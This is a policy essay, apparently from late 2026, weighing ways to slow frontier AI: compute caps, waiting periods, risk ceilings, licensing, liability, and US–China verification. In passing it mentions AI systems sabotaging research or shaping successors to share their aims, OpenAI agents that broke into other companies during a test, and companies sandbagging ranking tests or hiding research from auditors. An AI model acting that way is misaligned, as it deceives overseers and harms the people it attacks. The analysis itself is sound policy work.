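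The remaining 5% might be even smaller in practice. The same example company leaves 7% of its compute idle because of spare machines, downtime and newly installed racks. If the law counted idle compute, the company would exceed its 5% without running any experiments. It also uses 4% of its compute for programs that monitor for misuse by customers. If those did not count as serving customers, they would take up most of the 5%.

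In the simple model used earlier, the pace of discovery is the square root of labor times experimental compute, so a 92% cut in compute with the same labor would reduce the pace to 28% of what it was. But AI researchers also run on chips. If AIs did all the research and their numbers also fell by 92%, the pace would drop to 8%. The limit therefore slows a company more when it has automated more of its research, which is when supporters of pacing most want a limit to work.

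A percentage limit also loosens as companies buy chips. If the example company doubled its stock every year, its 5% would reach 640,000 chips again in under four years. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure AI capabilities regularly and adjust the shares. A cap fixed at a past level would also solve the problem. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) lists one such option, a cap at 10% of what a company spent on compute at the end of 2026.

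The most obvious way to cheat is to label capabilities research as safety research. The publication rule discourages this without requiring auditors to decide what a project is really for, because a company that hides a useful trick in its safety work has to give the trick to its rivals. However, some honest safety research, such as a study of how to get around a model's safeguards, is dangerous to publish and would need an exception or a place in the 5%. A company could also pay a friendly "customer" to do its research, so auditors would have to examine large customers too.

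Larsen and Dean's later plan, published in November, would first have each company log every job on its chips, classify the jobs and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would verify. Work that helps capabilities at all would count as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Larsen and Dean concede that they can't define this category precisely. But they argue that almost any limit on AI development needs records like these, since a company could obey the limit on the chips it reports and ignore it on the rest.

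With these records in place, they would cap capabilities research at 15% of compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably not enough. The August shares are much stricter, leaving a third as much compute for a longer list of uses.

Customers might benefit from either version at first, because the example company would probably have to cut its prices to raise its share of compute for customers from 19% to 70%. Later, they would have to wait longer for better models. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would move compute only once automated research passed a threshold of severe risk. This would avoid slowing research too early, but someone would have to notice the threshold in time, and outsiders have so far had trouble seeing how much research the companies have automated.

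### A delay before new models can do AI research

Under the third option, a company would have to wait a fixed time, perhaps nine months, after training a model before using it for AI research, but could sell it in the meantime. Lifland and colleagues recommend this lag as an alternative to the compute shares. They add that it would delay the point at which an AI system could sabotage research or shape the next model to share its own aims.

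Amodei proposes a similar but shorter wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend substantially. He calls it a control rod for the AI automation loop. The earlier estimate of 12 to 18 months of total delay, based on Häggström's example, is much too high if research continues during each wait with the previous model, which may be only slightly worse.

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait, like the one Anthropic has adopted, by 37 days. Lifland, using the same group's modeling, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The two estimates share most of their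 assumptions, so their agreement adds little confidence. Still, unless the model is badly wrong, waits of these lengths would not by themselves provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

A small calculation shows why the length matters so much. Suppose that better models double the speed of research every *D* months. A company that has to use models *L* months older than its best then loses a share of its research speed equal to

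1 − 2^(−*L*/*D*)

| Wait | Speed lost if research speed doubles every year | Speed lost if it doubles every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 10% |
| 60 days | 11% | 37% |
| 90 days | 16% | 50% |
| 9 months | 41% | 88% |

This doesn't account for how slower research also delays the next models. But it supports Amodei's comparison with a control rod, because the same wait slows research more when AI is improving faster. The wait also changes the incentive to race, since a company that finishes a model first can't immediately use it to pull further ahead.

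Evading a wait could be easier than hiding chips. Amodei's version covers models with "significantly greater capabilities," so a company might release a series of improvements that are each too small to count. Lifland says his estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every improvement. A company might also train a model continuously, so that nobody could say when training had finished, or assign the new model to safety work that also helped capabilities. To catch this, auditors would have to see which models employees used and for what. Westover suggests a cruder rule that bans the use of any model made after January 2026 for AI research. This would be easier to check, but it would become a very strict limit if nobody changed the date.

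In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed that the company with the top-ranked model agree not to use it for frontier research, and that everyone else have access to it (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Howard argues that the frontier then wouldn't advance "by definition" and that no company could gain a dangerous amount of power. He doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he argues that a company that wants to, and has the best model, should start with its own research.

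The frontier could still advance under this rule. Suppose company A's best model scores 100 on some index of ability and company B's scores 95. B uses A's model in its research and reaches 105. B then has to stop using its best model while A catches up. The proposal prevents a single company from compounding its lead, but it doesn't necessarily prevent fast progress. It reduces the incentive to race, because being in front becomes a handicap. But it also gives the leader a reason to hide its best model or deliberately do badly on the ranking tests, and it would require the leader to share models it might have good reason to withhold, as Anthropic withheld Mythos.

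### Limits based on risk

Unlike compute shares and waiting periods, the fourth option, a maximum level of risk, would reward companies for being careful. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company's work, and the government would require that risk to stay below a ceiling. Lifland and colleagues think this would be the ideal system if a government ran it well. For example, companies would have a reason to agree on safer algorithms that were ten times less efficient, because adopting them would lower every company's measured risk.

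Their example of a ceiling, an existential risk of 1% a month, is less strict than it sounds. A company at the ceiling for a year would run a risk of 1 − 0.99¹² = 11%. After five months, its risk would reach the 4.9% that Jones's model allows in one case for AI that brings 10% growth. If the ceiling applied separately to each of four companies, and their risks were independent, the total risk could reach 38% in a year.

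Measuring the risk is a bigger problem than choosing the number. The usual tool is a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes as an explicit, structured argument that a system is safe enough. A safety case can expose weak points in a developer's reasoning, but Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing one for a model capable enough to be dangerous. Assessors would have to rely on judgment under pressure from companies, and dangerous work could continue with official approval.

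Westover has other objections to making safety cases the main restraint on AI development. He compares blocking a model only when its deployment looks dangerous to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Thieves could steal a company's methods even if it never deployed the model. Companies might also skip rigorous tests, or not release models at all, to avoid producing evidence against themselves. He therefore wants a simple limit now and better risk assessment later. The AI Futures Project had recommended much the same order in August, putting the risk ceiling last because it would take the most preparation.

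Amodei prefers to link limits to safety from the start. His five principles for legislation, published on November 30, would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block their release, internal use or training.
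3. Embedded evaluators check that safety practices work as the company describes.
4. A new model that is significantly more capable waits 60 to 90 days before it can help to improve later ones.
5. An agency blocks the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

Risk assessments and embedded evaluators could reveal that a company is being reckless, but on their own they would not stop it from winning. The waiting period and the power to block models change what a reckless company can expect to gain.

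In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared AI to aircraft and called for the government to block or reverse the release of models that failed tests in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Five months later, he proposed extending this power to training. *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) describes the result as close to a license to train. The change makes sense because OpenAI's agents had broken into other companies during a test that summer, before there was any release for an inspector to stop.

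In September, Amodei also considered limiting compute for capabilities research. He now prefers thresholds because they encourage companies to make models safer, whereas a cap only slows the companies down. Parekh points out that a cap would also directly reduce demand for chips. Lifland still favors the cap. The choice depends mostly on whether anyone can measure capability and safety well enough to tell if safety has kept up with capability.

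Companies have started to work on measuring model capabilities, though no comparable measure exists for safety. Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's figures in response but warned of drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. A company at its limit could therefore keep improving its models by moving its effort to that stage. An index of many benchmarks would register the improvement, but companies could train for the tests, so Lifland and colleagues propose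 keeping some of them private.

### Standards bodies and licenses

In July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a new American standards body for frontier AI, modeled on FINRA, the industry-funded organization that polices American stockbrokers under government oversight. AI companies would fund the body, which would vet their models before release (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026) reports that companies would hand over new models 30 days before launch, and that the body could coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says nobody in the world knows what happens next*, participation would be voluntary at first and mandatory later.

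The 30 days would be a small burden on companies, and industry money could pay for expert staff and large tests that a government agency might not be able to afford. But while the scheme was voluntary, the least careful company could stay out. Even a mandatory check before launch would not cover a model that its developer kept for internal research. The part of the scheme that could change the race is the power to coordinate a slowdown, but without a law behind it, a slowdown would raise the same antitrust problems as any other agreement among competitors.

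Industry analysts quoted in *Google DeepMind執行長呼籲成立AI標準機構 加強監管前沿技術* ("Google DeepMind's chief calls for an AI standards body"; 葉, 2026) disagreed about whether an industry could police itself. One said companies have to put shareholders first, so only an outside regulator could protect the public. Another expected the member companies to dominate the working groups that wrote the standards, but still preferred imperfect standards soon to waiting for perfect ones. A third thought self-regulation could well work when companies shared a catastrophic risk, and suggested the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations as a better model than FINRA. But a government regulator backs that institute, so the comparison also supports having one back the AI standards body.

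OpenAI's June proposal would make testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, mandatory from the start. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block a model, and that a developer could release it anyway if the tests were not finished by a deadline. If CAISI could test two models a month and companies submitted five, three would go on sale without a complete test, and companies would have no reason to want the agency to hire more staff. If models had to wait until testing was complete, understaffing would delay their release, and companies would probably lobby for a bigger agency.

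A licensing requirement reverses the default, since a company may not proceed until the regulator agrees. Unlike ordinary fines, it can also deny companies what they are racing for, but only if the license covers it. If they are racing to sell a product, a license to sell it is enough. If they are racing to build an AI system that designs its own successors, a company can get much of the benefit without selling anything, so the license would have to cover training and internal use.

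The law must also specify which models need a license. A common suggestion is to set a threshold based on training compute, which a company can estimate before it begins. LawAI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends using such thresholds to select models for closer scrutiny, which spares small companies and universities, but not as a measure of danger. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* notes that models now also gain ability by using more compute when they answer a question, which a training threshold doesn't count. A company could therefore stay below the threshold in training and make up some of the difference afterward.

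### Liability and taxes on risk

A government could use liability law to make companies pay for the harm they cause, instead of approving or forbidding anything in advance. People who are harmed would sue the company responsible. In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Arnold and Bullock argue that this suits a technology whose risks are uncertain. Officials don't have to predict which precautions will work, and the company, which knows the most about its own models, has a reason to find out.

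Liability gives developers too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $10 billion because it can't lose more than it has. Mandatory insurance could raise the amount available for compensation, and insurers would want to inspect the developer before setting a premium, but no insurer could cover a catastrophe that ruined the insurer too.

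Weil and colleagues treat insurance as a supplement to liability. They also oppose "safe harbors," which protect a company from lawsuits if it follows approved practices, because nobody has yet identified practices that reliably work. Amodei similarly writes, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that obeying AI laws should not shield a company from liability, and that neither regulation nor liability is enough alone.

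A tax on risk would charge a company before any disaster, so it would not depend on what the company had left afterward. In a short race, though, it would have to be very large. At a risk of 0.6 in the example from Han and colleagues, a safe company gets 50 per round against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe company gets 60 and 30. With a tax of *T* on each round of unsafe work, competition selects safety when

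50 + 0 > (60 − *T*) + (30 − *T*)

which requires *T* to be above 20. The whole market for current products is worth only 4 per round in this example, so an unsafe company would have to borrow against the prize to pay its taxes. A tax that looked enormous next to annual sales could still be too small.

Such a tax also requires officials to know who is working unsafely, which is difficult for the same reasons as enforcing a risk ceiling. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes taxing research compute, which is easier to measure. The tax would rise with the amount a company uses, up to a hard cap. He expects this to do less harm than taxing all AI use, banning new data centers or pausing training for six months. Unlike a tax on risk, it would charge a careful company as much as a careless one that uses the same amount of research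 compute, so it would slow the race without rewarding safety.

### A single state-led project

Governments could also end the race at home by putting all frontier development into one project. No domestic rival could then overtake it during a safety test. In most of the formal models, fewer competitors means lower risk. A single project would also be easier to guard than several companies.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers how the US government might run a centralized AGI project. The project would keep assessing whether it was on course to control systems more intelligent than people, and would remain able to abandon rapid development if it was not. Staff would have to report to higher levels at regular intervals and whenever compute passed certain thresholds. These rules are sensible, but the government would be checking its own work, probably in secret.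 *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies as safer and more legitimate than a project run by one state.

A national project might also speed AI up. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that one could bring forward the growth of training compute by two years. They note that a US commission on relations with China had recommended a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. A government that sets up a project for that purpose would replace a commercial race with an international one. Merging the companies therefore counts as pacing only if the people in charge want to go slowly.

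### Can governments be trusted with these powers?

Regulators may judge the risks badly. Amodei acknowledges that they often know too little to weigh complicated costs and benefits, and that a technology's effects can be hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Because of these doubts, Anthropic supported only laws that required companies to disclose what they were doing in 2023 and 2024. Amodei thinks the dangers are now clear enough for tests to target them. His view is more convincing for cyberattacks, which have happened, than for loss of control over systems that nobody has built.

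Grace thinks people worry too much about getting the rules wrong. She argues that the harm from too much regulation is tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that badly designed rules will usually just slow development. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases within ten years would not call the harm from too much regulation tiny. Her argument also overlooks the possibility that assessors could wrongly certify a dangerous model as safe. That mistake wouldn't slow development, but it would leave the public with less protection than it thought it had and give the company an official document to show its critics.

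Rules may also favor the companies that help write them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the head of the leading company choose the remedy. Under the 70% rule, a new developer with no product yet could not legally do research on its own chips, because it would have no customers to give 70% of them to. An exemption for small companies would fix this, though a large company might then pay exempt ones to do its research. Hassabis suggests putting independent experts on his proposed body. This would dilute the members' influence, but they would still fund it.

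The most serious objection is that officials could abuse the power to stop AI development. They could threaten to block a company's next model unless the company dropped a lawsuit, changed how its models answered political questions or accepted a military contract. Recent events make such abuse easy to imagine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest frontier models, citing security concerns it did not define. The Pentagon had already labeled the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow some military uses.

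Amodei's answer is to restrict the power. In June he wanted it to cover only the four listed dangers, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. In November he added that blocking a model should follow a well-defined administrative process. He would also let licensed private organizations do the testing, so that officials would have to explain a decision that went against the evidence. But "loss of control" is a flexible phrase, and evidence about national security is often secret. A company whose rivals are three months behind would also lose its lead if it spent four months overturning an unjust order in court.

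Simple rules leave less room for abuse. An official can more easily make a false claim that a risk is unacceptable than a false claim that a training run took place, and Lifland and colleagues warn that their risk ceiling would be especially vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government. Yet they also want the government to adjust the compute shares, and Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. Without that discretion, an agency would soon be enforcing outdated numbers. Amodei also wants to let states set stricter rules than federal law, which would offer some protection against a federal agency that is too lenient, but none against one that uses its powers to punish a company.

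Lifland accepts that decisions to block models would be contested and cause many huge problems, but he still prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work on the public's behalf. Some evidence also suggests that governments will intervene even without a law setting out how. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported in July that fears about cyberattacks had already forced American officials to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

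Improvised limits on the pace of development would have a weak legal basis. Lifland and colleagues believe that the government could order companies to slow down today with little preparation. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that no existing statute mentions limits on training or compute use. The president would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers, which the Supreme Court has refused to extend to peacetime tariffs, or on the Defense Production Act, which nobody has used to control the pace of a technology. A new statute would make a slowdown more likely to survive in court and would give companies a written standard to hold officials to. Anthropic had no such standard in June, when the government did not say what its security concerns were.

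## Slowing down when other countries may not

A law that slows American companies does not bind Chinese ones. President Trump has rejected a slowdown on these grounds, saying that the United States leads China and that "whoever wins AI, wins," according to a TechRadar article also titled *Pacing the Frontier*. The objection depends on four claims: that China would carry on at full speed, that the slowdown would outlast the American lead, that a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than an American one, and that this extra danger would outweigh any gain in safety. Amodei accepts the third claim, writing that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still wants a slowdown, provided that the United States seeks China's cooperation and keeps its controls on exporting advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China.

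### The gap in models and the gap in chips

On Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and late 2025, ranging from 4 to 14. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report from an American think tank, gives more recent scores of 163 for Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point gap represents about four months. It may represent less time now. In a comparison of open-weight and closed models in early 2026, Epoch AI found that eight points corresponded to four months, a rate at which five points would be two and a half months.

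Other reports describe the two countries as nearly level. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported that Stanford's AI Index put the gap at 2.7%, and in October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%. But Fable 5's five-point lead is also only 3% of its score, so a small percentage can still represent months of work.

The gap in compute is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that a site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centers in China, has the computing capacity of 81,000 H100s, an Nvidia chip from 2022 that researchers use as a unit. That is about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will make a quarter as many AI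 chips as Nvidia this year, each about a seventh as powerful, and will stay around four years behind until 2030.

Together, those fractions mean that Huawei produces roughly 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. That ratio overstates the gap between the countries, because Nvidia sells chips around the world and China has chips from other sources. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage at about nine to one.

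China is in a better position on electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that its huge expansion of power supply could help it narrow the gap with the United States. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data centers in China and 56 in the United States. But extra power is of limited use without good chips, and smuggling would not easily make up for a lack of them. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

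### How quickly would the United States lose its lead?

Parrack argues that the United States has room to slow down because its main advantage is compute. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack thinks this would make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, roughly the square root of the compute ratio.

The same square-root rule gives a rough idea of what the domestic limits described earlier would do. Suppose that both companies would otherwise spend 64% of their compute on making models more capable, that the American company is four months ahead, and that neither copies the other.

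| Limit on the American company's capabilities research | Its speed compared with the Chinese company | Time until its lead is gone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 times | The lead grows |
| 15% of compute | 0.9 times | About 3.5 years |
| 5% of compute | 0.5 times | About 8 months |
| Complete pause | 0 | 4 months |

On these assumptions, the objection is strong against a pause and fairly weak against a moderate cap. But the top row doesn't fit recent history. If American companies were working almost twice as fast, they should have pulled steadily ahead. Instead, SCSP's figures show their lead on Epoch AI's index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then widening to about 9 by November 2025. Either compute matters less than the rule implies, or Chinese companies make up much of the difference in other ways, such as learning from American work.

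Parrack's second argument is that the country with more chips can also run more copies of its models. If China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match that and still have about 17 times as much compute as China left for everything else. This is reassuring if AI matters mostly through its use in the economy and defense. It is less reassuring in a short race, where the first company to automate its research might gain a permanent lead over rivals with more copies of a weaker model.

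### Less to copy and less to steal

Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have worse algorithms to steal and weaker American models to distill. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers. According to SCSP, Anthropic has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts, to four Chinese companies. These are a competitor's allegations, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the companies learned.

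tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and other routes. The strength of the argument depends on how large the American part is. Suppose China currently progresses as fast as the United States, a share *s* of its progress comes from American work, and the United States then slows to half speed. If the American contribution also halves, China's speed becomes

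(1 − *s*) + *s*/2

If *s* is 20%, China continues at 90% of its old speed and closes a four-month gap in 10 months. If *s* is 80%, it continues at 60% and needs 40 months. Once China catches up, it has nothing left to copy and must rely on its homegrown speed of 1 − *s*. That speed is 0.8 if *s* is 20%, which is enough to overtake a country moving at 0.5, but only 0.2 if *s* is 80%, which is too slow to take the lead.

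Nobody has a good estimate of *s*. SCSP acknowledges that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores can't separate their work from the effects of distillation. Chinese companies could also keep learning from existing American models for a while after new ones stopped appearing.

Supporters of a slowdown sometimes add that it would give American companies time to protect their work. Parrack considers the current lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal model weights or algorithms overnight. That is a good reason for better security, but protecting the lead this way would also weaken the effect that Lifland and colleagues describe. If American companies prevented all copying, China would advance at its homegrown speed whether or not the United States slowed down.

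The claim that China would race ahead regardless is also uncertain. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and warn that an American sprint could provoke it to start. Chinese policymakers could change their minds, especially if an American slowdown put the lead within reach. Rendall and colleagues also name two dangers that the objection leaves out: a race could make war more likely, and people could lose control of a superintelligence whichever country built it.

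### What an agreement would have to settle

If both countries slowed down, neither would have to gamble on the other's speed. Their agreement would need four parts:

- A limit, such as a maximum amount of compute for one training run or a maximum share for research.
- A trigger, which could be a date, a serious accident or a test showing that a model can do most AI research.
- An end condition, because without one each side might fear that the other would leave first, or that the restrictions would never end.
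- Verification fast enough to catch a violation before it decides the race. If the lead is only four months, an annual inspection would be nearly useless.

The limit is probably the hardest part to negotiate, because the countries start from different positions. Suppose the United States has 900 units of compute and China has 100. If each may use 15% for capabilities research, the United States keeps 135 units and China 15, which preserves the American advantage. If each may use 15 units, they are equal, but the United States has to give up most of its research and China relatively little. The United States would presumably prefer the percentage limit, and China the fixed one.

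*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American frontier companies and dozens of strong Chinese ones. The two governments could still sign an agreement covering all of them, but Beijing would have more companies to supervise and American inspectors would have more places to visit.

### What inspectors could see and miss

| Method | What it can establish | What it can miss |
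|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Roughly how many chips a country has, and who bought them | Smuggled or secretly made chips, and what anyone does with them |
| Satellite images | Large sites and their approximate power | Small or disguised sites, and the exact number of chips |
| Inspection of data centers | The number and type of chips at a declared site | Undeclared sites |
| Monitoring of workloads | Whether chips are training models or serving customers | Training disguised as other work |
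| Evaluators on site | What staff are working on and what their models can do | Secret teams, and staff who are afraid to talk |

Few companies make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could in principle follow each chip from the factory to a data center. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes a database that uses customs and production data to estimate where AI chips are. Finding out what the chips are used for is harder. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't find out how China uses its compute without something like a "know your customer" rule, which would require sellers of computing power to identify their customers.

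The study of Horinger shows that satellite images can reveal a lot about a data center, but only imprecisely. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on the buildings and estimated how much heat they could remove, which implied 286 megawatts of capacity for computing equipment. They then estimated which chips Huawei would have installed. Their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so the site could hold 60,000 more than their central estimate. If each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, those extra chips could carry out about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. That is three times Epoch AI's rough estimate for training GPT-5 in 2025, and it falls within the margin of error for a site that analysts were already watching. Everlyn and colleagues report that published estimates of China's total data-center capacity differ by a factor of 15.

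Inspectors inside a data center could count the chips. To check what the chips are being used for, they could record samples of a computation and rerun them on a machine that both sides trust, or measure the traffic between groups of chips. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because a model generates enormous numbers of answers during training, and this can look like serving customers. Close monitoring also gives inspectors a chance to steal the methods they are examining. Embedded evaluators would raise the same problem, since a government would hesitate to give a rival's experts the same access as an employee.

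A hidden data center would escape inspections, monitoring and evaluators, because these work only at sites the inspectors know about. Combining these methods therefore adds less protection than it seems to, unless chip records are good. Intelligence agencies and rewards for whistleblowers could help find undeclared sites.

Fudan University's June analysis of Anthropic's call for a possible pause is pessimistic about the idea. It points out that companies can train models covertly in private data centers, that no independent inspection body exists, and that AI might go through several generations while diplomats negotiate. It adds that an agreement could not cover the thousands of startups, universities and open-source groups that also work on AI.

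The last point is weaker than it looks, because Somala and Bye note that training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which very few of those groups have. But better algorithms will reduce that number, so verification might become harder the longer governments wait. The Fudan analysis also raises a problem on the American side. In May, eight technology companies agreed to run their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, and the United States would be reluctant to give Chinese inspectors access to that work.

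### A negotiated slowdown, a halt, or the threat of sabotage

Proposals for handling the race between countries differ in how much trust they require. *AI 2040: Plan A*, by the AI Futures Project, describes an international effort to control the pace of frontier AI development, in which countries coordinate before any of them regulates seriously at home. Lifland and colleagues wrote soon afterward that it may be better to start with domestic rules and extend them abroad as early as possible.

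Negotiating first spares either country from slowing down alone, but it delays any slowdown until they agree. Starting at home would let the United States test its auditing methods on its own companies and show China that they work. But a country that has already slowed down has less to offer in exchange for a rival's restraint. A possible compromise, based on the table above, is a moderate cap at home that barely reduces the lead, with the offer of a stricter one if China accepts it too.

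Researchers who want a halt have drafted much stricter agreements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published one in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, monitor those above 10²², and restrict research that could lead to superintelligence. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 21 times the permitted maximum. The halt would last until development could proceed safely. *A Narrow Path*, which the campaign group ControlAI published in 2024, instead proposes to prevent superintelligence for 20 years.

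The institute's draft would also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, while Horinger could do it in under nine hours. Such low limits leave a wide margin for error, because a cheater would have to hide a lot of equipment to get near the frontier. But they also require far more inspections than a limit on the largest companies. A ban on dangerous research would also be hard to enforce against people working with pencil and paper. The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for what it proposes.

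Deterrence does not require a treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued that a country would sabotage any rival that seemed about to dominate the world with AI. It could begin by spying, then secretly disrupt training runs, then openly attack data centers or their power supply, first with cyberattacks and eventually with weapons. Each country would expect this and hold back. The paper calls this arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction."

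The threat gives a country a reason for restraint even if it distrusts its rival completely. But nobody has defined which projects would justify an attack, and countries would have to rely on spies to verify what their rivals are doing. Suppose a rival has a 5% chance of making a bid for dominance in a given year, and intelligence agencies detect 90% of real bids but also raise a false alarm in 10% of the years without one. About two-thirds of their alarms would then be false. Attacking on such evidence could start the kind of war that Rendall and colleagues fear. Sabotage may also do little to stop progress that comes from better algorithms, because a company can copy them to another site.

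Deterrence would therefore be safer if it were backed by treaty verification. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang themselves recommend that countries state in advance what would provoke each response, and build data centers away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

### The hotline, the "Cold War playbook" and the chips

Diplomats are still far from any of these arrangements. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) says the visit made the handling of AI issues more pragmatic. Xi Jinping's return visit to Washington was set for September 24, and Asia Times reported beforehand that frontier AI risks and intellectual property protection would be near the top of the agenda. It also reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted to talk because it feared it was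 losing.

According to Amodei, the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. A hotline doesn't limit or verify AI development, but it could be valuable in a crisis. In RAND's war game, the players' response to a cyberattack depended on whom they blamed. A quick message from Beijing that its own networks were also under attack might prevent a serious mistake, if Washington believed it.

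Less than two weeks before the summit, Beijing had reacted angrily to Amodei's first essay on pacing, calling the proposed slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook," TechRadar reported. The foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that confrontation would only disrupt global AI governance. In the essay, Amodei had called a Chinese lead in AI a grave danger to the world and urged the United States to hold the line on export controls, so Beijing had reasons to object unrelated to the pace of AI. Its willingness to discuss AI at the summit suggests that it was not ruling out cooperation. The Fudan analysis of Anthropic's June proposal is also suspicious of the company's motives, but American researchers share many of its doubts about verification.

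Each side's main demand of the other concerns export controls. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* suggests that Beijing hopes to forestall new ones. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 performs about as many operations as an H100, so three million would match about 37 data centers like Horinger. A sale that large could remove much of the margin that makes an American slowdown feasible.

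Keeping the controls makes diplomacy harder, though. China has less reason to sign an agreement that freezes it in second place, and the controls push it to build a chip industry whose output would be harder for foreigners to track. The United States could instead offer chips as part of a deal, in limited numbers and on condition that they report their location and that inspectors can visit them. It would give up some of its lead in exchange for better verification. If China broke the agreement, Washington could stop further sales, but the chips it had already delivered would keep working.

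## Earlier technologies that governments tried to slow

Attempts to slow a technology have worked best when the people who had to slow down could soon resume or sell something else. Biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments for seven months in 1974 and 1975, American polio vaccinations stopped for a few weeks in 1955, and chemical companies came to support a 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Efforts to control nuclear weapons were much less successful. Frontier AI shares features with all four cases, but it most resembles nuclear weapons because of its military value and the size of the potential reward.

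### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

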